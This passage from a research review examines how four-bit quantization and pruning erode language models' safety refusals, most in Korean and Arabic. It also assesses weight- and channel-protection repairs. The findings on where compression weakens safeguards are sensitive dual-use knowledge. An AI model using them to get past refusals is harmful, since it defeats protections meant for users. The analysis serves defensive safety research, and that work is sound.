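| Qwen2.5 7B | Korean | 81.3% | 74.5% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 72.3% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma 7B | English | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B | Korean | 50.9% | 43.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
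| Gemma 7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 55.8% | 56.0% | 62.4% |

Both four-bit methods lowered the share of safe replies in Korean and Arabic in every model, while the English share rose about as often as it fell. We would expect this pattern if compression removes weakly trained refusals first. Qwen2.5 7B is the most informative case because its original scores were similar in all three languages, yet GPTQ lowered only the Korean and Arabic scores.

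Rarity is one of several possible explanations. The refusals in Korean and Arabic may have smaller margins, and GPTQ and AWQ may favour the languages in their calibration text. Unrelated and nonsensical replies formed a separate category, so a lower share of safe replies can also mean that the model lost some of its ability to write in the language. Comparing refusals with harmless tasks in the same language would help separate these explanations.

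### Keeping critical weights at full precision

Critical Weight Protection, the repair in the last column, keeps some weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to four with AWQ. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by

$$\text{SafeScore}(w) = I_{\text{safe}}(w) - \beta\, I_{\text{general}}(w)$$

where each *I* is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, calculated on harmful requests for the first term and general instructions for the second. It measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. They add a similar score for social bias and protect the weights with the highest totals.

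Protecting the weights took a lot of memory, because the main experiments kept 60% of them at 16 bits and rounded the rest to four. That averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, not counting the space needed to record which weights are protected. This saves 30% of the original memory, while rounding every weight to four bits saves 75%. Protecting only 20% of the weights, which averages 6.4 bits, worked nearly as well in English tests on Llama 3.1.

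The gains in Korean and Arabic are too large to come only from restoring the model's original behaviour. Llama 3.1 gave safe replies to 15.2% of Korean requests at full precision and to 66.1% with protected weights. A protected weight keeps its original value, so protecting every weight would only return the model to 15.2%. Something else must have raised the rate of safe replies. The remaining rounding errors may have happened to push the model towards refusal, as in one of Kaya's Llama copies. The model may also have started refusing harmless requests in these languages. The study found no loss on a general test of instruction-following, but that test was in English.

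The English results are mixed, because plain AWQ had only small effects in English, some good and some bad. On one set of requests, it raised Gemma 7B's rate of harmful replies from 5.4% to 8.0%. Protection lowered the rate to 6.6%, which seems to have partly reversed the increase. On the same requests, Llama 3.1 gave harmful replies 6.1% of the time at full precision, 6.0% with AWQ and 4.3% with protection, so there was no increase to reverse. Al Hakim and colleagues also compared their score with another way of choosing which weights to protect, which did better on one English test of harmful requests and worse on another. They did not test protecting the same number of *random* weights, which would have shown whether the choice of weights matters.

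The score comes close to selecting rarely used weights, since it subtracts a weight's importance for general text. But an average squared gradient, like the average curvature in the study of memorised text, can't distinguish a weight that is used rarely from one that is used weakly. Changing β, which sets how much general importance lowers a weight's score, made little difference to the results.

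### Pruning that adapts to the prompt

Dynamic pruning decides at run time which parts of the network to skip. One such method, Probe Pruning, runs a small sample of the input a few layers ahead to estimate which channels matter, then skips the lowest-scoring ones. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) used Probe Pruning as their baseline and added a check for harmful prompts.

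They recorded in advance how strongly each channel responds to harmful and to harmless prompts. Their method compares the activity on a new prompt with both records. If the activity is closer to the harmful record, the method first keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels, and then chooses the other channels to keep by the usual score. The number of skipped channels stays the same.

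With 30% of channels skipped, Llama 2 7B refused at a rate of 0.57, compared with 0.38 under Probe Pruning and 0.32 under random pruning. In Gemma 3 12B, the relative gain over Probe Pruning was 13%. Llama 2's accuracy at telling harmful from harmless prompts also rose from 62% to 74%, counting the unpruned model's decisions as correct, so the extra refusals weren't just indiscriminate caution. Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its results table, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

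The only extra computation the method needs is the probe and the check, but it depends on recognising the harmful prompt first. Patel and colleagues took the stored prompts and the test prompts from the same dataset, which makes recognition easier than it would be with an unfamiliar kind of attack.

The choice of channels also limits what the experiment shows about rarity. The method ranks channels by how active they are on harmful prompts, so it protects channels that are strongly active on every prompt as well as rare ones. Random *pruning* is also a different control from random *protection*, which would protect the same number of channels chosen at random.

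### What successful protection proves

When protection restores lost refusals, it shows that the protected weights matter for refusal and that the ordinary method had damaged them too much. A simple approximation shows why this isn't yet evidence about firing rates. On a given harmful request, let $g_w$ be the change in the model's lead for refusing when weight *w* changes by one unit, and let Δ*w* be the error that compression adds. For small errors, the lead changes by about

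$$\Delta m \approx \sum_w g_w\, \Delta w$$

Protecting a group of weights removes their terms from the sum. A group might contribute −0.04 because it has a sensitivity of 4 and an error of −0.01, or because it has a sensitivity of 1 and an error of −0.04. Protecting the group restores the same amount in both cases, but the error is unusually large only in the second. The rare-firing hypothesis requires larger errors in the weights that serve rarely active features.

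To test that, researchers would have to compare rare and common weights that matter equally for refusal. They could use an SAE trained on chat logs to find refusal-related features, measure how often each one fires in ordinary conversations, and trace which weights it depends on most. They would then form two groups of weights with equal size and equal total sensitivity, one serving rare features and the other common ones. After compressing the whole model, they would restore each group in turn and count the refusals that come back. They would also restore a random group of the same size to measure how much any restoration helps, and test harmless requests to check whether the model had merely become more cautious.

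The hypothesis predicts that restoring the rare group brings back more refusals than restoring the common group. Repeating the experiment with several compression methods would help explain why. If the difference appeared with Wanda but not with magnitude pruning or round-to-nearest, the likely cause would be Wanda's reliance on average inputs. If it appeared with all three, rare features probably have smaller weights. If restoring the common group helped just as much under every method, a low firing rate would not explain why refusals are fragile.
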